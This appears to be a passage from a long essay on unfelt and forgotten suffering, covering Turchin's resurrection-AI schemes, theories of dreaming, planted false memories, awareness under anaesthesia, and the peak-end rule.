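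Integrated information theory implies otherwise, and if it is right, the switch could be quite simple. An AI could run the woman on special hardware whose physical structure supports consciousness, move her program to an ordinary computer just before the fire, and move it back afterwards. The program would run exactly as before, so her screams and memories would be as accurate as if she had felt the burns, but there would be almost no experience. Chalmers argues against this kind of view, and if he is right, the woman would still feel the burns. The AI could not find out by asking her, because she would give the same answers on either machine.

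### What the switch costs in accuracy

If Chalmers is right, the AI has to change the processing during the fire by replacing the woman with something organised differently from a person in agony. A script could replace her for a few seconds of screaming. But the more closely the replacement matches the workings of her brain, the better it will predict what the fire does to her, and the more likely it is that someone feels the pain.

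Turchin acknowledges this problem. He writes that if an AI could work out how an ordeal would leave a mind without running that mind, it would not need to simulate humanity at all. Anyone who wants to come back as an exact copy must go through all their suffering again. In his toothache example, a man lies awake all night and has to decide in the morning whether to pay for an implant. No record of his choice survives. The AI can simulate the night and see what he decides, or it can skip the night and choose for him at random.

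One random choice may not matter much, but the effects of many add up. If a life contains ten such nights, each followed by a choice between two options, picking at random gets all ten right once in 1,024 attempts on average. A predictor that is right 90% of the time gets all ten right in about 35% of attempts. Surviving records would help with the choices, but much less with the private changes of mind behind them.

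Turchin proposes making the choices with a quantum random number generator. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every outcome then happens in some branch of the universe, so the man who bought the implant comes back in one branch and the man who didn't in another. This may console someone who thinks about all the branches together, but a widow reunited with her husband in one branch would probably meet someone whose past differs slightly from that of the man she married.

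The length of the ordeal matters as well. Someone caught in a fire for three minutes says little, and the AI could copy most of it. A prisoner who is tortured for months talks to his cellmates, works out which guards he can trust and decides whether to give up a name. Whatever replaces him must do all this as he would have, so it needs much of his organisation, which makes it much less clear that nobody is suffering. The switch therefore works less well the longer the agony lasts, though long agonies are probably the most worth preventing.

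Many people whose pain reaches Turchin's threshold die, which makes the AI's task easier. A woman who dies in the fire makes no later decisions in the simulated history for the AI to get wrong. The AI also doesn't need to give her a memory of burning, because she could wake in the afterlife remembering smoke instead.

### When the memory itself hurts

*Back to the Future* opens with a fire that Turchin once heard in the middle of the night. The windows of a ground-floor apartment were barred, and a young girl inside burned to death. He writes that he will never forget the screams. If an AI re-ran that night with the switch in place, the girl would not feel the worst of it, but the neighbours would hear the same screams and her parents would grieve just as much. The switch would not spare them, because their distress, though real, would fall well below a threshold set at burning to death.

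Survivors could still suffer from remembering an agony they never felt. In the online discussion, Turchin said that a memory of intense suffering is not itself intense. That is often true, and people can describe a past kidney stone calmly. But in *Back to the Future* he notes that strong memories of pain can be traumatic in post-traumatic stress disorder, and he has the AI also soften them. A survivor of the kitchen fire might dread going near a stove, or wake from nightmares of burning. In a flashback, she would feel the terror of being back in the burning kitchen, even though she had felt nothing during the fire itself.

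The flashbacks could add up to a lot of suffering. Suppose the AI skips 20 minutes of agony, and the woman then has ten minutes of flashbacks a week for ten years. That is 5,200 minutes, or 260 times as long as the skipped agony. If a minute of flashback is even 1/260 as bad as a minute of burning, the flashbacks involve at least as much suffering as the switch prevented. These numbers are invented, and most survivors may do much better. The switch still spares her the 20 minutes, since the flashbacks would also have followed if she had felt the fire, but it may not prevent most of the suffering the fire causes her.

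The AI could give her a milder memory, but then she might go back to cooking, which the woman in the original history never did. It could also switch off her experience during each flashback and the dread before it, but the more it switched off, the more it would remove of the life it was trying to give back. In the afterlife, the AI would no longer have a history to match, so it could soften the memory as much as she liked.

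### Making copies of the moment when the pain stops

Turchin has a separate scheme for what he calls curing past suffering, in which people do feel the pain. It relies on a person's uncertainty about which of many identical people she is. If someone makes 100 copies of a person and puts 99 in red boxes and one in a green box, each copy should be 99% confident that its box is red.

Imagine a woman dying of cancer, in agony at midnight. Somewhere else, perhaps in another universe, a benevolent AI creates 1,000 copies of her as she would be one second later, except that they are free of pain and learn that they no longer have cancer. They still remember the agony. Turchin argues that if a copy is as much her as the original is, then at midnight she has a chance of about 99.9% of finding herself among the copies. The original is still in pain one second later, so the AI repeats the procedure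 for the next second. Even one copy per second would reduce her chance of still being in the hospital bed to 1 in 1,024 after ten seconds. The AI doesn't need to know who she was. In Turchin's most ambitious version, many AIs in different universes generate minds at random until they have covered every possible sufferer.

An earlier version, *Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty*, had the AI copy the moment of agony itself, which would have multiplied the agony a thousandfold. Turchin defended this by arguing that a tenth of a second of intense pain is bearable. One commenter replied that it is still a tenth as bad as a full second. Turchin then changed the scheme so that the AI copies only the moment after the pain.

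The change removes the extra agony but none of the original. If the woman suffers for an hour before she dies, the scheme leaves her 3,600 seconds of pain as they were and adds 3.6 million relieved people. Switching off her experience in a re-run would instead keep the re-run from adding any agony to the original hour. Turchin concedes that the scheme cannot reduce the number of painful moments and says that its purpose is to give each of them an immediate way out. Several commenters were not persuaded. One said that the person would still have suffered, and that an AI could add happiness by creating happy people who don't resemble anyone in agony. Another said that someone in the middle of intense suffering would take no comfort from knowing that people who used to be just like them were now happy.

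Whether the scheme helps the dying woman depends on what makes someone the same person over time. Turchin assumes that a later moment is hers if it includes a memory of the earlier one, even if nothing in the earlier moment caused the later one. On that assumption, the copies remember an agony that they felt. If being the same person requires a causal connection, the copies are new people with randomly generated memories of an agony that none of them felt, and the woman who did feel it is still in the hospital bed.

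## Dreams and false memories, where remembering may come without experience

Bostrom's simulators and Turchin's AI would both have to write memories of pain into people who never felt it. Two philosophers have suggested that sleeping brains do something like this every night. On their view, someone who wakes up remembering a nightmare may never have felt the terror, though most people assume they did. If the terror never happened, remembered but unfelt suffering already exists, and the makers of a simulated world would have a natural example to copy.

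### Malcolm and Dennett on dreaming

Norman Malcolm, who also rejected Russell's five-minute world, attacked the usual view that dreams are experiences we have during sleep in *Dreaming* (1959). He held that the criterion for someone's having dreamt is that they tell a dream on waking, and that nothing could count as checking this report against an earlier experience. A man who climbed a mountain in a dream did not climb one while asleep. Malcolm thought that, in the same way, being frightened in a dream does not imply being frightened while asleep.

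The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Dreaming* sets out two further arguments from Malcolm. The first is that being sound asleep means being aware of nothing, so having an experience during sound sleep would be a contradiction. The second is that nobody can knowingly say "I am asleep" while asleep, from which Malcolm inferred that sleepers cannot make judgements at all.

Few philosophers accept Malcolm's view. Putnam pointed out that if neurologists discover that a virus causes multiple sclerosis, they are still talking about multiple sclerosis. In the same way, researchers who use eye movements to find out when people dream are still talking about dreams. Thomas Nagel replied that Malcolm had at most shown something about the word "experience", which leaves open what goes on in our minds while we dream. In *Reporting dream experience*, Windt (2013) similarly argues that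 nobody can work out what sleep feels like by analysing concepts.

Daniel Dennett thought that evidence could settle whether dreams are experiences. In "Are Dreams Experiences?" (1976), he proposed that the brain composes dreams without anyone experiencing them and inserts them into memory at waking, like a cassette. In one version, the brain composes the story during the night, and the sleeper first becomes aware of it on waking. In another, the brain picks a story at the moment of waking from a library of "undreamed dreams" with various endings. In both versions, there is nothing it is like to dream, although "it is like something to have dreamed".

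Emmett (1978), in *Oneiric experiences*, describes a related possibility, in which confused waking thoughts come with a mistaken feeling of remembering. Dennett also imagined a technology that could cause such errors deliberately. In Bulkeley's retelling in *The Inception Files*, it could make people believe they had dreams that never occurred, and make others believe they had not had dreams that did occur. If the dreams were nightmares, the first group would have implanted memories of terror, and the second would have suffered without remembering it.

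### Dreams that seem to foresee the alarm clock

Dennett once dreamt that he spent a long time looking for his neighbour's goat. When the goat bleated, the sound turned out to be his alarm clock. The French scholar Alfred Maury had a long dream about the French Revolution that ended at the guillotine, and woke to find that his headboard had fallen on his neck. In an experiment that Dennett cites, someone dripped water onto a sleeper's back. The sleeper reported dreaming that he was singing in an opera when water fell on the soprano. In the dream, he ran to her, bent down and felt it dripping on his own back.

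Dennett concluded that the brain can put together the whole dream after the alarm rings, including the long search for the goat that seems to have come first. If he had lived through the dream in order, he would have started looking for the goat before the alarm rang, so the alarm could not have been the reason for the search. It would then seem that he foresaw the sound or that the ending was a coincidence, and he rejected both explanations.

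Coincidence may explain more than he allowed. Suppose one alarm in 500 fits the plot of a dream strikingly well. Someone who wakes to an alarm 250 days a year would have a dream like that about every two years, and would probably tell people about it and forget the other 499 mornings.

Sleepers can also anticipate some of these events. Dennett had set the alarm himself, and many people wake at their usual time without one. Maury's headboard may have been wobbling before it fell. A car backfiring would be a much better test, since no sleeper could expect it. However, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Dennett made up his backfiring example. Researchers could wake people with unpredictable sounds and count how often the dream builds up to the right one. They could also secretly switch off an alarm that a sleeper has set. If the sleeper still woke from a dream that led up to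 its ringing, the story had probably developed during sleep.

Even a convincing case would not show that dreams are unfelt. Rosen (2013), in *What I make up when I wake up*, argues that people have experiences during sleep but often invent part of the story when they wake. Dennett may have been dreaming about a farm when the alarm rang, and he may have added the search for a goat as he woke. This explains the puzzle without denying that he had an experience while asleep.

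### What sleep laboratories can rule out

In the 1950s, researchers discovered that sleepers go through periods of rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, when the brain is about as active as in waking life. Eugene Aserinsky and Nathaniel Kleitman questioned sleepers 27 times during these periods and got reports of detailed dreams 20 times. In later work summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dreams and Dreaming* (2015), sleepers reported dreams after 81.9% of awakenings from REM sleep and 43% of awakenings from other sleep.

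William Dement and Kleitman then tested whether dreams take time. According to Simply Psychology's *Dement and Kleitman (1957)*, they found that REM sleep was related to how long dreams last and whether people recall them. They woke five people either 5 or 15 minutes into a REM period and asked them to judge from their dream how long it had been. The sleepers were right 92 of 111 times (83%), while guessing would have been right about half the time.

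If the brain always took a ready-made story from a library at the moment of waking, the story's length should be unrelated to the length of the REM period. The result is therefore strong evidence against that version of Dennett's theory. It isn't evidence against the other version, because a brain that composed a story for 15 minutes without anyone experiencing it would probably produce a longer one than a brain that composed for five.

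Lucid dreamers, who know that they are dreaming, provide stronger evidence because they can signal during the dream with their eye muscles, which REM sleep does not paralyse. Stephen LaBerge and his colleagues showed this in 1981, using patterns of eye movement agreed with the dreamers beforehand. Dennett's reply to people who reported lucidity on waking was that a story can include a character who realises he is dreaming, but these signals were sent before waking.

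One of LaBerge's participants signalled that he was lucid, flew about, and then signalled that he had woken up. He was still dreaming, and he signalled again when he realised this. After waking, he described all of this before anyone showed him the recording, and his account matched it. In another experiment, dreamers signalled, counted to ten and signalled again, and LaBerge concluded that dreamt time passes at about the same rate as waking time. *The new science of sleep* describes lucid dreamers in a brain scanner who signalled before clenching first one dream hand and then the other. Their brain activity matched that of people clenching a real hand.

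These results rule out the idea that a lucid dream is always a story the brain makes up on waking. A defender of Dennett can still say that the sleeping brain carried out a rehearsed instruction without awareness. Rosen finds this implausible because an automatic response could occur in any period of sleep, whereas the signals occur only with reports of lucid dreams. Counting to ten before signalling also looks deliberate.

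Rehearsal is an even weaker explanation when the dreamer does not know the question in advance. Konkoly, Appel and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep*, asked sleepers questions they had not heard before. A 19-year-old who had previously had only two lucid dreams signalled that he was dreaming and heard an experimenter say "8 minus 6". Within three seconds, he moved his eyes left and right twice to answer 2.

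Four laboratories tested 36 people and tried 158 times to question them during lucid dreams that the sleepers had signalled. The sleepers didn't respond to 60.1% of the attempts, and raters could not agree on what the response was in another 17.7%. The sleepers gave 29 right answers and five wrong ones, so about 85% of the clear answers were right. All the right answers came from six people. In 379 attempts with sleepers who neither signalled nor later reported a lucid dream, the researchers got one right answer.

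It is hard to see how a sleeper could work out 8 minus 6 without access consciousness of the question. A sceptic could still say that the sleeper did so without phenomenal consciousness, but could say the same of anyone who does arithmetic while awake, so the doubt would not be specific to dreams.

The better defence is that lucid dreams are unusual. Perhaps people become conscious in a dream only when they become lucid, and ordinary dreams are as unfelt as Dennett suggested. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that lucidity often comes gradually. It quotes a dreamer who found himself crawling along a pavement in a dangerous part of San Francisco, wondered why he couldn't walk, became frightened, and only then realised that he was dreaming. This suggests that he was conscious before he was lucid, but his evidence for the earlier fear is a memory. Dennett could say that the dreamer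 became conscious at the moment of realisation, with a memory of crawling already in place.

That is possible, but consciousness would then have to switch on just as the dreamer becomes suspicious. A simpler explanation is that he was conscious throughout and began to think more critically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, revised in January 2026, reports that philosophers now tend to agree that dreams are experiences. The evidence that lucid dreams are experienced is about as good as the evidence that other people have experiences while awake. The evidence for ordinary dreams is good but less direct.

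### Was the terror in a nightmare felt?

People with REM sleep behaviour disorder lack the paralysis that normally keeps dreamers still. Some of them punch or run in bed, and on waking they often describe a dream that fits, such as fighting off an attacker. If the dream matches the movements, their brains did not invent the attack on waking. But someone who accepts Dennett's theory can say that the brain composed the scene and moved the body without any experience of fear.

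Researchers could ask a lucid dreamer during a nightmare whether she is afraid. Konkoly and colleagues got correct yes-or-no answers from a dreaming 20-year-old with narcolepsy, who tensed one facial muscle for yes and another for no. But a "no" would be weak evidence about ordinary nightmares, because a lucid dreamer would know that the threat was not real. According to Metzinger, recognising a bad state as a mere representation can be enough to prevent suffering.

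People can also act during sleep and not remember it later. Konkoly and colleagues cite an experiment in which Mazza and colleagues aimed 20 laser pulses at the hand of a patient with epilepsy during REM sleep. Such pulses hurt her when she was awake. She responded to 11 of the 20 with the finger movement she had used while awake, but remembered nothing afterwards. She may have felt pain and forgotten it, or she may have moved her finger without feeling any pain.

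Even if Dennett is right, nightmares cause some suffering. On his theory, the dreamer first experiences the nightmare as she wakes, and if she sits up with her heart pounding, that fear is real. His theory changes how long the fear lasts. Suppose a woman has one ten-minute nightmare a week for 50 years. If she feels the fear during each one, she spends about 433 hours in terror. If she feels it only for the ten seconds after each one, she spends about seven.

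The laboratory evidence favours the larger figure, but we can't tell from the time people spend in REM sleep how much of it was frightening. If Rosen is right, a woman who remembers being chased for ten minutes may have felt vaguely uneasy for nine of them and invented the chase when she woke. Another dreamer may have been terrified and remember only a silly story.

She may also have had nightmares she doesn't remember at all. Nir and Tononi note that when researchers systematically wake sleepers, they find that people greatly underestimate how often they are conscious during sleep. But neurological patients who say they have stopped dreaming are no more likely to have memory disorders than patients who still dream, so they have probably lost the experience itself, not just the memory of it.

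### Memories of distress that experimenters planted

Dreams are a doubtful example of remembering without experience. False memories of waking life are a better one, because researchers can make up an event and then see whether anyone remembers it. In 1995, Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 people accounts of four childhood events. Relatives had supplied three of them, and Loftus and Pickrell had invented the fourth, in which the participant got lost in a shopping mall. Six of the 24 later reported remembering at least part of the invented event.

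*Lost in the mall again* (Murphy, Dawson and colleagues, 2023) repeated this with 123 people in Ireland. The researchers left out anyone whose relative thought the participant might really have got lost. In a typical invented story, a five-year-old ran ahead to the sweets aisle, lost her mother and cried until an elderly lady helped her. Participants wrote down what they remembered and then discussed the events in two interviews, one to two weeks apart. The interviewers encouraged them to keep thinking in case more came back. The researchers coded 15% as having a false memory at the written stage, 19% at the first interview and 35% at the second.

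The rate depends a great deal on who is judging and what counts as a memory.

| Measure | Rate |
|---|---|
| Researchers coded a full or partial memory | 35% |
| Researchers coded a full memory | 8% |
| Participants said that they remembered the event | 14% |
| Participants said that they believed it had happened but didn't remember it | 52% |
| Mock jurors, reading 111 of the interviews, thought that the person was remembering | 39% |
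| Andrews and Brewin's estimate from the same data | 4% |

Murphy and colleagues counted a memory as full if the participant substantially remembered the event, and as partial if they remembered any part of it, however minor. One person's partial memory consisted of a nice old lady and the relief of seeing their mother again. The coders often disagreed about how to classify a memory.

Bernice Andrews and Chris Brewin reanalysed the data and argue in *People Likely Aren’t as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought* (2025) that some of these recollections could have been true. They found that the participants with supposed false memories had reported only a quarter of the suggested details, and that half of their reports could have come from real events. *Still Lost in the Mall* rejects their 4% estimate on the grounds that human memory is reconstructive. If people rebuild a memory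 from fragments whenever they recall it, a false memory may well contain some real fragments. Szojka (2025), in *Is It Time To Leave The Shopping Mall Behind*, says the replication reignited the debate over how to define and categorise false memories.

The disagreement matters for unfelt suffering. One participant with a full memory described searching the aisles twice, growing anxious, and then feeling fearful and angry at perhaps having been left behind. If that never happened, the participant has a detailed memory of distress that nobody felt in that shop. But the participant did not recall the brother who was supposed to have been there, the old lady, or choosing any sweets, so the memory looks rather like a real one of getting lost somewhere else. Murphy and colleagues accept that three of their participants may really have been lost, though excluding them only lowers the rate from 35%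 to 33%.

The planted memories were also weaker than real ones. Participants with a false memory rated its clarity at about 3 out of 10, compared with 6 for the true events. When the researchers revealed that one of the four stories was fake, 85% of all participants picked the right one, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They may have done this partly by elimination, since families often talk about the true events. The mock jurors could not use elimination. When they read an interview with someone who said they remembered the event, they believed 70% of the time that it had happened.

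A false memory can evoke emotion. Participants with a false memory rated how much each memory evoked a thought, emotion or image, giving the invented event an average of 4.7 out of 10 and the true events 5.9. This somewhat supports the worry that survivors in Turchin's re-run would be distressed by remembering an agony they never felt.

Getting lost for a few minutes is much milder than breaking a leg, and the researchers deliberately avoided traumatic events. Nearly every participant in such a study has been frightened and separated from a parent at some point, so their brains can build the false memory out of fear they once felt. The makers of a simulated world could probably do the same for the woman on the icy step if she had broken a bone before. Bostrom's suggestion that all memories of suffering are false would be harder to carry out, because she would have no real pain to draw on.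 The makers could copy a memory from someone outside the simulation who had been in agony, but it is unclear whether a person who had never felt pain could remember what it was like.

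## Operations in which pain may be felt and then forgotten

A patient may feel pain during surgery and be unable to remember it afterwards. This is the reverse of a false memory of getting lost in a shop, which seems to record a fear that nobody felt there. Doctors can look for this pain while it happens, since they are in the room.

Dennett (1978), in *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain*, starts from a real medical mistake. Curare, a South American arrow poison, paralyses the voluntary muscles but does not dull pain. In the 1940s some doctors took it for a general anaesthetic and used it in major surgery. Their patients lay still during the operations, but once they could speak again, they complained that they had felt every stroke of the scalpel. The doctors didn't believe them, perhaps because most of the patients were small children. Other doctors accepted the complaints only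 after a colleague took curare himself and confirmed them in detail.

Dennett then imagined mixing curare with a second drug, which would not affect experience or memory for some hours but would then erase all memory of those hours. Patients would be in agony during the operation but unable to show it, and they would not complain afterwards. He thought most people would refuse this mixture even if it were cheaper and safer than an anaesthetic, though he had met a few who said they would take it.

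He also asked how anyone knows that ordinary anaesthesia is different. Anaesthetists routinely add a paralysing drug, and several of their other drugs interfere with memory. The patient would therefore lie still and later remember nothing whether or not the operation hurt.

No real drug has exactly the powers that Dennett imagined. The nearest he knew of was scopolamine. In a footnote, he quotes a prominent anaesthesiologist as saying that when staff suspect a patient was awake, "we give scopolamine to get us off the hook". The anaesthesiologist added that it worked only some of the time. Newer drugs such as midazolam mainly stop new memories from forming, so a dose given after the worst is over may not erase the memory of it.

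Dennett based his own answer on brain research. General anaesthetics suppress the reticular formation, a network in the brainstem that arouses the cortex. Signals from the wound still reach the cortex but die out before the brain finishes analysing them, and Dennett argued that people normally feel pain only when the brain completes that analysis. This is a good reason to think that a deeply anaesthetised patient feels nothing. But a particular patient may not be deeply anaesthetised, because anaesthetists keep the dose as low as they safely can.

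Dennett also mentions a theory that some anaesthetics make the brain forget each moment as it passes. A patient who forgets quickly enough may never recognise the pain, and it is then unclear whether to call it erased or unfelt. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991) he went further and argued that, over fractions of a second, there is no fact about whether someone had an experience and lost it or never had it. That may be right about a tenth of a second, but during a two-hour operation a paralysed patient has time to recognise the pain, dread the next cut and wonder why nobody has noticed.

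### Conscious people who appear unconscious

In 2008 the anaesthesiologist George Mashour and the philosopher Eric LaRock used the term "inverse zombies" for patients who are conscious during an operation but seem not to be. The term comes from the zombies of philosophical thought experiments, which seem conscious but aren't. Mashour and LaRock pointed out that inverse zombies, unlike ordinary ones, are found in real hospitals.

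The strictest sort of inverse zombie would be conscious but physically identical to something unconscious, like a rock that had feelings. A patient on curare differs physically from an unconscious one, because her brain is doing what any brain in agony does, and electrodes on her motor nerves could pick up her attempts to move. Functionalists can therefore easily say that she is in pain, though people who judge by behaviour would miss it.

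Machines may also misclassify a patient who is awake but paralysed as unconscious. In *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures*, Halder, Juel and colleagues (2026) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of six volunteers who were first awake, then awake but completely paralysed, and then paralysed under deep sedation. They trained a classifier to tell ordinary wakefulness from sedation, which it did almost perfectly with several measures, and then ran it on the recordings of awake paralysis. When it used a popular measure of the signal's complexity, it labelled all of those recordings as unaware, apparently because much of what the measure had been tracking was muscle activity. The strength of alpha waves, a slower rhythm, gave the right answer 93% of the time, but Halder and colleagues doubt that it would work for every anaesthetic, and six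 people is a very small sample.

### The isolated forearm technique

A simpler method is to leave the patient one hand to signal with. Pandit (2025), in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*, traces it to the 1970s. It works like this:

1. The anaesthetist usually warns the patient that someone may ask her to move her hand during the operation.
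2. She receives the anaesthetic and stops responding.
3. The anaesthetist inflates a cuff around one upper arm, tightly enough to stop blood from flowing into the forearm.
4. The paralysing drug goes into the other arm and reaches every muscle except those below the cuff.
5. Someone asks her to squeeze their hand, and to squeeze twice if she is in pain.
6. After the operation, the researchers ask what she remembers.

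The cuff can come off once most of the drug has moved from her blood into her other muscles.

Two international studies used the technique shortly after intubation, the insertion of a breathing tube into the windpipe. *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (Sanders, Gaskell and colleagues, 2017) covered adults of all ages. The responders were younger on average than the other patients, so Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues repeated the test on people aged 18 to 40 in *Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults* (2022). In the table, their figures for pain and memory come from the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022).

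| Study | Patients | Squeezed | Signalled pain | Remembered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and colleagues | 260 | 12 (4.6%) | 5 (1.9%) | None of the 253 questioned |
| Lennertz and colleagues | 338 | 37 (11%) | Nearly half of those who squeezed | Nobody remembered the commands; one person clearly recalled the surgery |

According to ScienceAlert, the patients in the second study heard 16 words under anaesthesia, and the researchers prompted them to recall the words an hour after they woke up.

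Rates were much higher in earlier studies. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* (Chauhan and Khan, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which 34.8% of 1,131 patients responded. Those studies averaged about 50 patients each, and some researchers had deliberately kept the anaesthetic light, so the newer figures are probably a better guide to ordinary operations. Even the newer figures depend on how anaesthetists work, since patients in both studies were less likely to respond if they had kept receiving anaesthetic between going under and intubation.

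Far fewer patients remember being awake. Peter Sebel and colleagues interviewed 19,575 American patients for a study published in 2004, and 25 of them (0.13%) remembered it. At that rate, it happens to about 26,000 Americans a year, according to Onderzoek met mensen, a Dutch register of medical research. Other researchers have found lower rates. *Inhalation of volatile anesthetics via a laryngeal mask* reports that a review committee confirmed 16 cases among 61,436 patients, or about one in 3,800. Pandit cites a British audit that found one case in 8,000 operations with a paralysing drug and one in 136,000 without.

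In the 2017 study, the share of patients who squeezed was about 35 times Sebel's rate of recall. In the 2022 study, it was more than 80 times that rate. These ratios are rough because the patients differed between studies and the squeezes were recorded only in the few minutes after intubation, while the memories could come from any part of an operation. But the ratios leave little doubt that patients who respond usually forget responding.

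Remembering nothing is very weak evidence of having felt nothing. In the group of young adults, 11% responded to commands. None of the 37 responders remembered the commands, so the true share who would remember is probably below 8%. If a patient from this group remembers no commands, the chance that she squeezed someone's hand falls from 11% to no lower than about 10%.

People can even forget pain from just before they lose consciousness. Injections of propofol, a common anaesthetic, often sting, and many patients visibly react. In *Incidence and predictors of postoperative recall of propofol injection pain*, 102 of 1,043 patients (9.8%) remembered the sting the next day, with no clear difference between those who had reacted at the time and those who hadn't.

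### What a squeeze can show

A patient who squeezes on request has to hear the words, understand them and act on them. The squeeze is therefore good evidence of access consciousness, as was a sleeper's answer to "8 minus 6" with eye movements. A second squeeze to report pain is stronger evidence, because a simple reflex would not depend on the meaning of the question.

Some of the squeezes may still have been meaningless twitches. To check, Lennertz and colleagues also read out nonsense statements. Thirteen people responded only to the command, and four responded only to the nonsense. If the words made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen about 5% of the time, so the words probably mattered, but the evidence is not strong. The four may also have been conscious, since a groggy person might squeeze at the sound of any voice.

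Pandit raises a more interesting doubt. Someone in agony with one hand free would surely wave it about, yet patients in these studies rarely move until asked. By contrast, patients who have had no paralysing drug sometimes jerk when the surgeon cuts, but none of the 300 such patients in two studies moved on command.

His explanation is that paralysis itself rouses the brain. When lower parts of the brain send a command to move, they also send a copy to the cortex, which can compare it with feedback from the body. If the feedback signals no movement, the mismatch wakes the cortex. A patient with one working hand is therefore more alert than one who can move freely, but less alert than one who is completely paralysed.

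If this is right, the technique detects people in an odd, passive state that may involve little suffering. It would also mean that most patients who receive a paralysing drug are worse off, because they have no cuff on their arm and can't move at all. On Pandit's account, total paralysis rouses patients more than any other condition, and those who remembered being awake found the inability to move even more distressing than the pain. The forearm studies could therefore underestimate how many patients without a cuff are awake.

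Pandit doesn't claim to know whether the squeezes are conscious. Even a conscious, truthful signal of pain might not mean suffering, since some patients on morphine report pain that they no longer mind. The signals also came after doctors put a tube down patients' throats, so we can't infer from them how many people feel the scalpel.

A patient who doesn't squeeze the anaesthetist's hand when asked may still be conscious. Pandit thinks that a patient who doesn't respond to repeated commands is certainly well anaesthetised. But *General Anesthesia*, a review of consciousness research, distinguishes connected consciousness from disconnected consciousness, in which someone has experiences that are cut off from their surroundings, as in a dream. Patients rarely remember either kind, and a patient having a nightmare might not hear the anaesthetist. *Are we really unconscious in “unconscious” states?*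 (Nilsen, Juel and colleagues, 2022) points out that both behaviour and later reports can be misleading about whether someone was unconscious.

Despite these doubts, five people in the 2017 study were asked during general anaesthesia whether they were in pain and squeezed to say yes. Anyone who would believe the same signal from a patient who had lost her voice needs a special reason to dismiss all five. It seems likely that at least some of them felt pain and then completely forgot it.

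### How people remember pain that they do not forget

Patients can also misremember how much pain they felt, even when they are awake throughout. In 1993 Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had 32 students hold one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students held the other hand in water at the same temperature for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. The longer trial included all the discomfort of the shorter one and added more, yet 22 of the students (69%) chose it when asked which of the two to repeat.

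Kahneman explained this with the peak-end rule, which says that people judge a past experience roughly by the average of its worst moment and its last. Suppose a procedure hurts at a steady 6 out of 10 for ten minutes. The peak and the end are both 6, so the patient remembers it as a 6. If the doctor adds five minutes at 2 out of 10, the average falls to 4, although the total pain rises from 60 to 70 units (intensity multiplied by minutes). Under this rule, how long the pain lasts does not affect how people remember it, which psychologists call duration neglect.

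In 1996 Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman tested this on 154 patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. The patients rated their pain every minute and later judged how bad the whole procedure had been. Some procedures took a few minutes and others more than an hour, but patients did not remember the long ones as especially bad. Their later judgments followed how much pain they had felt at the worst moment and during the last three minutes.

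A later trial, in 2003, randomised 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the tube in place for a short time at the end, which was uncomfortable but hurt less than the earlier part of the procedure.

| Measure | Usual procedure | Extended procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the final moments (out of 10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Remembered unpleasantness of the whole procedure (out of 10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |

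The patients with the extended procedure were also somewhat more likely to come back for another colonoscopy in later years.

Half a point out of ten is a small difference, and later researchers have questioned parts of the theory. Stephanie Tully and Tom Meyvis argued in 2016 that the end of an experience has no special weight in memory just because it is the end. In 2022 Balca Alaybek and colleagues combined 174 results and found that the peak-end rule predicts people's judgments well, but only about as well as the simple average of all the moments. Duration made almost no difference. Some of the students with cold hands may also have remembered both trials accurately and preferred the one that got better.

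Duration neglect is the finding that matters most for erased suffering, and it has held up best. A patient may remember an hour of pain as no worse than ten minutes at the same level. If we measured suffering by what people remember, a doctor could extend the pain from ten minutes to an hour without adding to the patient's suffering. Dennett's mixture would also count as a perfect painkiller, because the patient would remember no pain.

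### Does erased suffering count?

On Conscious Entities (2013), a blog about the philosophy of mind, the blogger thinks that terrible pain matters even if the person forgets it completely, but reports that a friend disagrees. When Sanders surveyed members of the public about awareness during surgery, most did not think that amnesia alone was good enough, but a surprisingly large minority thought that awareness was fine as long as the patient didn't remember it.

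A case in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) seems to support the minority. A patient needs an operation that is safe but extremely painful, and he can't have an anaesthetic because he has to cooperate with the surgeon. Afterwards, a drug removes his memory of it. He wakes up and asks the nurse whether he has had his operation yet, but she can't tell which of two patients he is. Either he suffered for ten hours yesterday, or he will suffer for one hour later today. Parfit says he would much prefer to have had the ten hours, and most people who hear the case agree.

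The patient's preference would be different at another time. Suppose on Monday he can choose between ten hours of pain on Tuesday and one hour on Thursday, both followed by the drug. He will choose the one hour. If he wakes on Wednesday unsure which he chose, he will hope it was the ten. Neither operation has become more or less painful since Monday. His hope depends on Tuesday being past and Thursday being still to come, so it is a poor guide to whether ten hours of erased agony are less bad than one hour of agony to come.

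The amnesia doesn't cause the relief either. In a variant of the case, the patient remembers being in pain the day before, and he still wants the pain to be in the past. Parfit used the drug mainly so that the patient wouldn't know which operation was his.

People also seem to lose this preference when the pain is someone else's. Parfit imagines hearing that his mother, in a distant country, has a fatal illness and will suffer for months before she dies. He then learns that the news was out of date, and that she has already suffered for months and died. He doubts that he would be greatly relieved. A surgeon or the maker of a simulated world is also judging someone else's pain, and so has no reason to count it for less because it is over.

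All of this fits the view that the harm is complete when the pain is felt. On this view, an amnesic drug given on Tuesday evening doesn't make the pain of Tuesday afternoon any less bad. Someone who burns to death never remembers it, and neither does a patient who dies on the operating table after an hour paralysed and in agony. If pain mattered only through later memories, the pain of dying wouldn't matter at all, which is very hard to believe. Hardly anyone, moreover, would stop dreading an operation without anaesthetic on hearing that they would forget it by evening.

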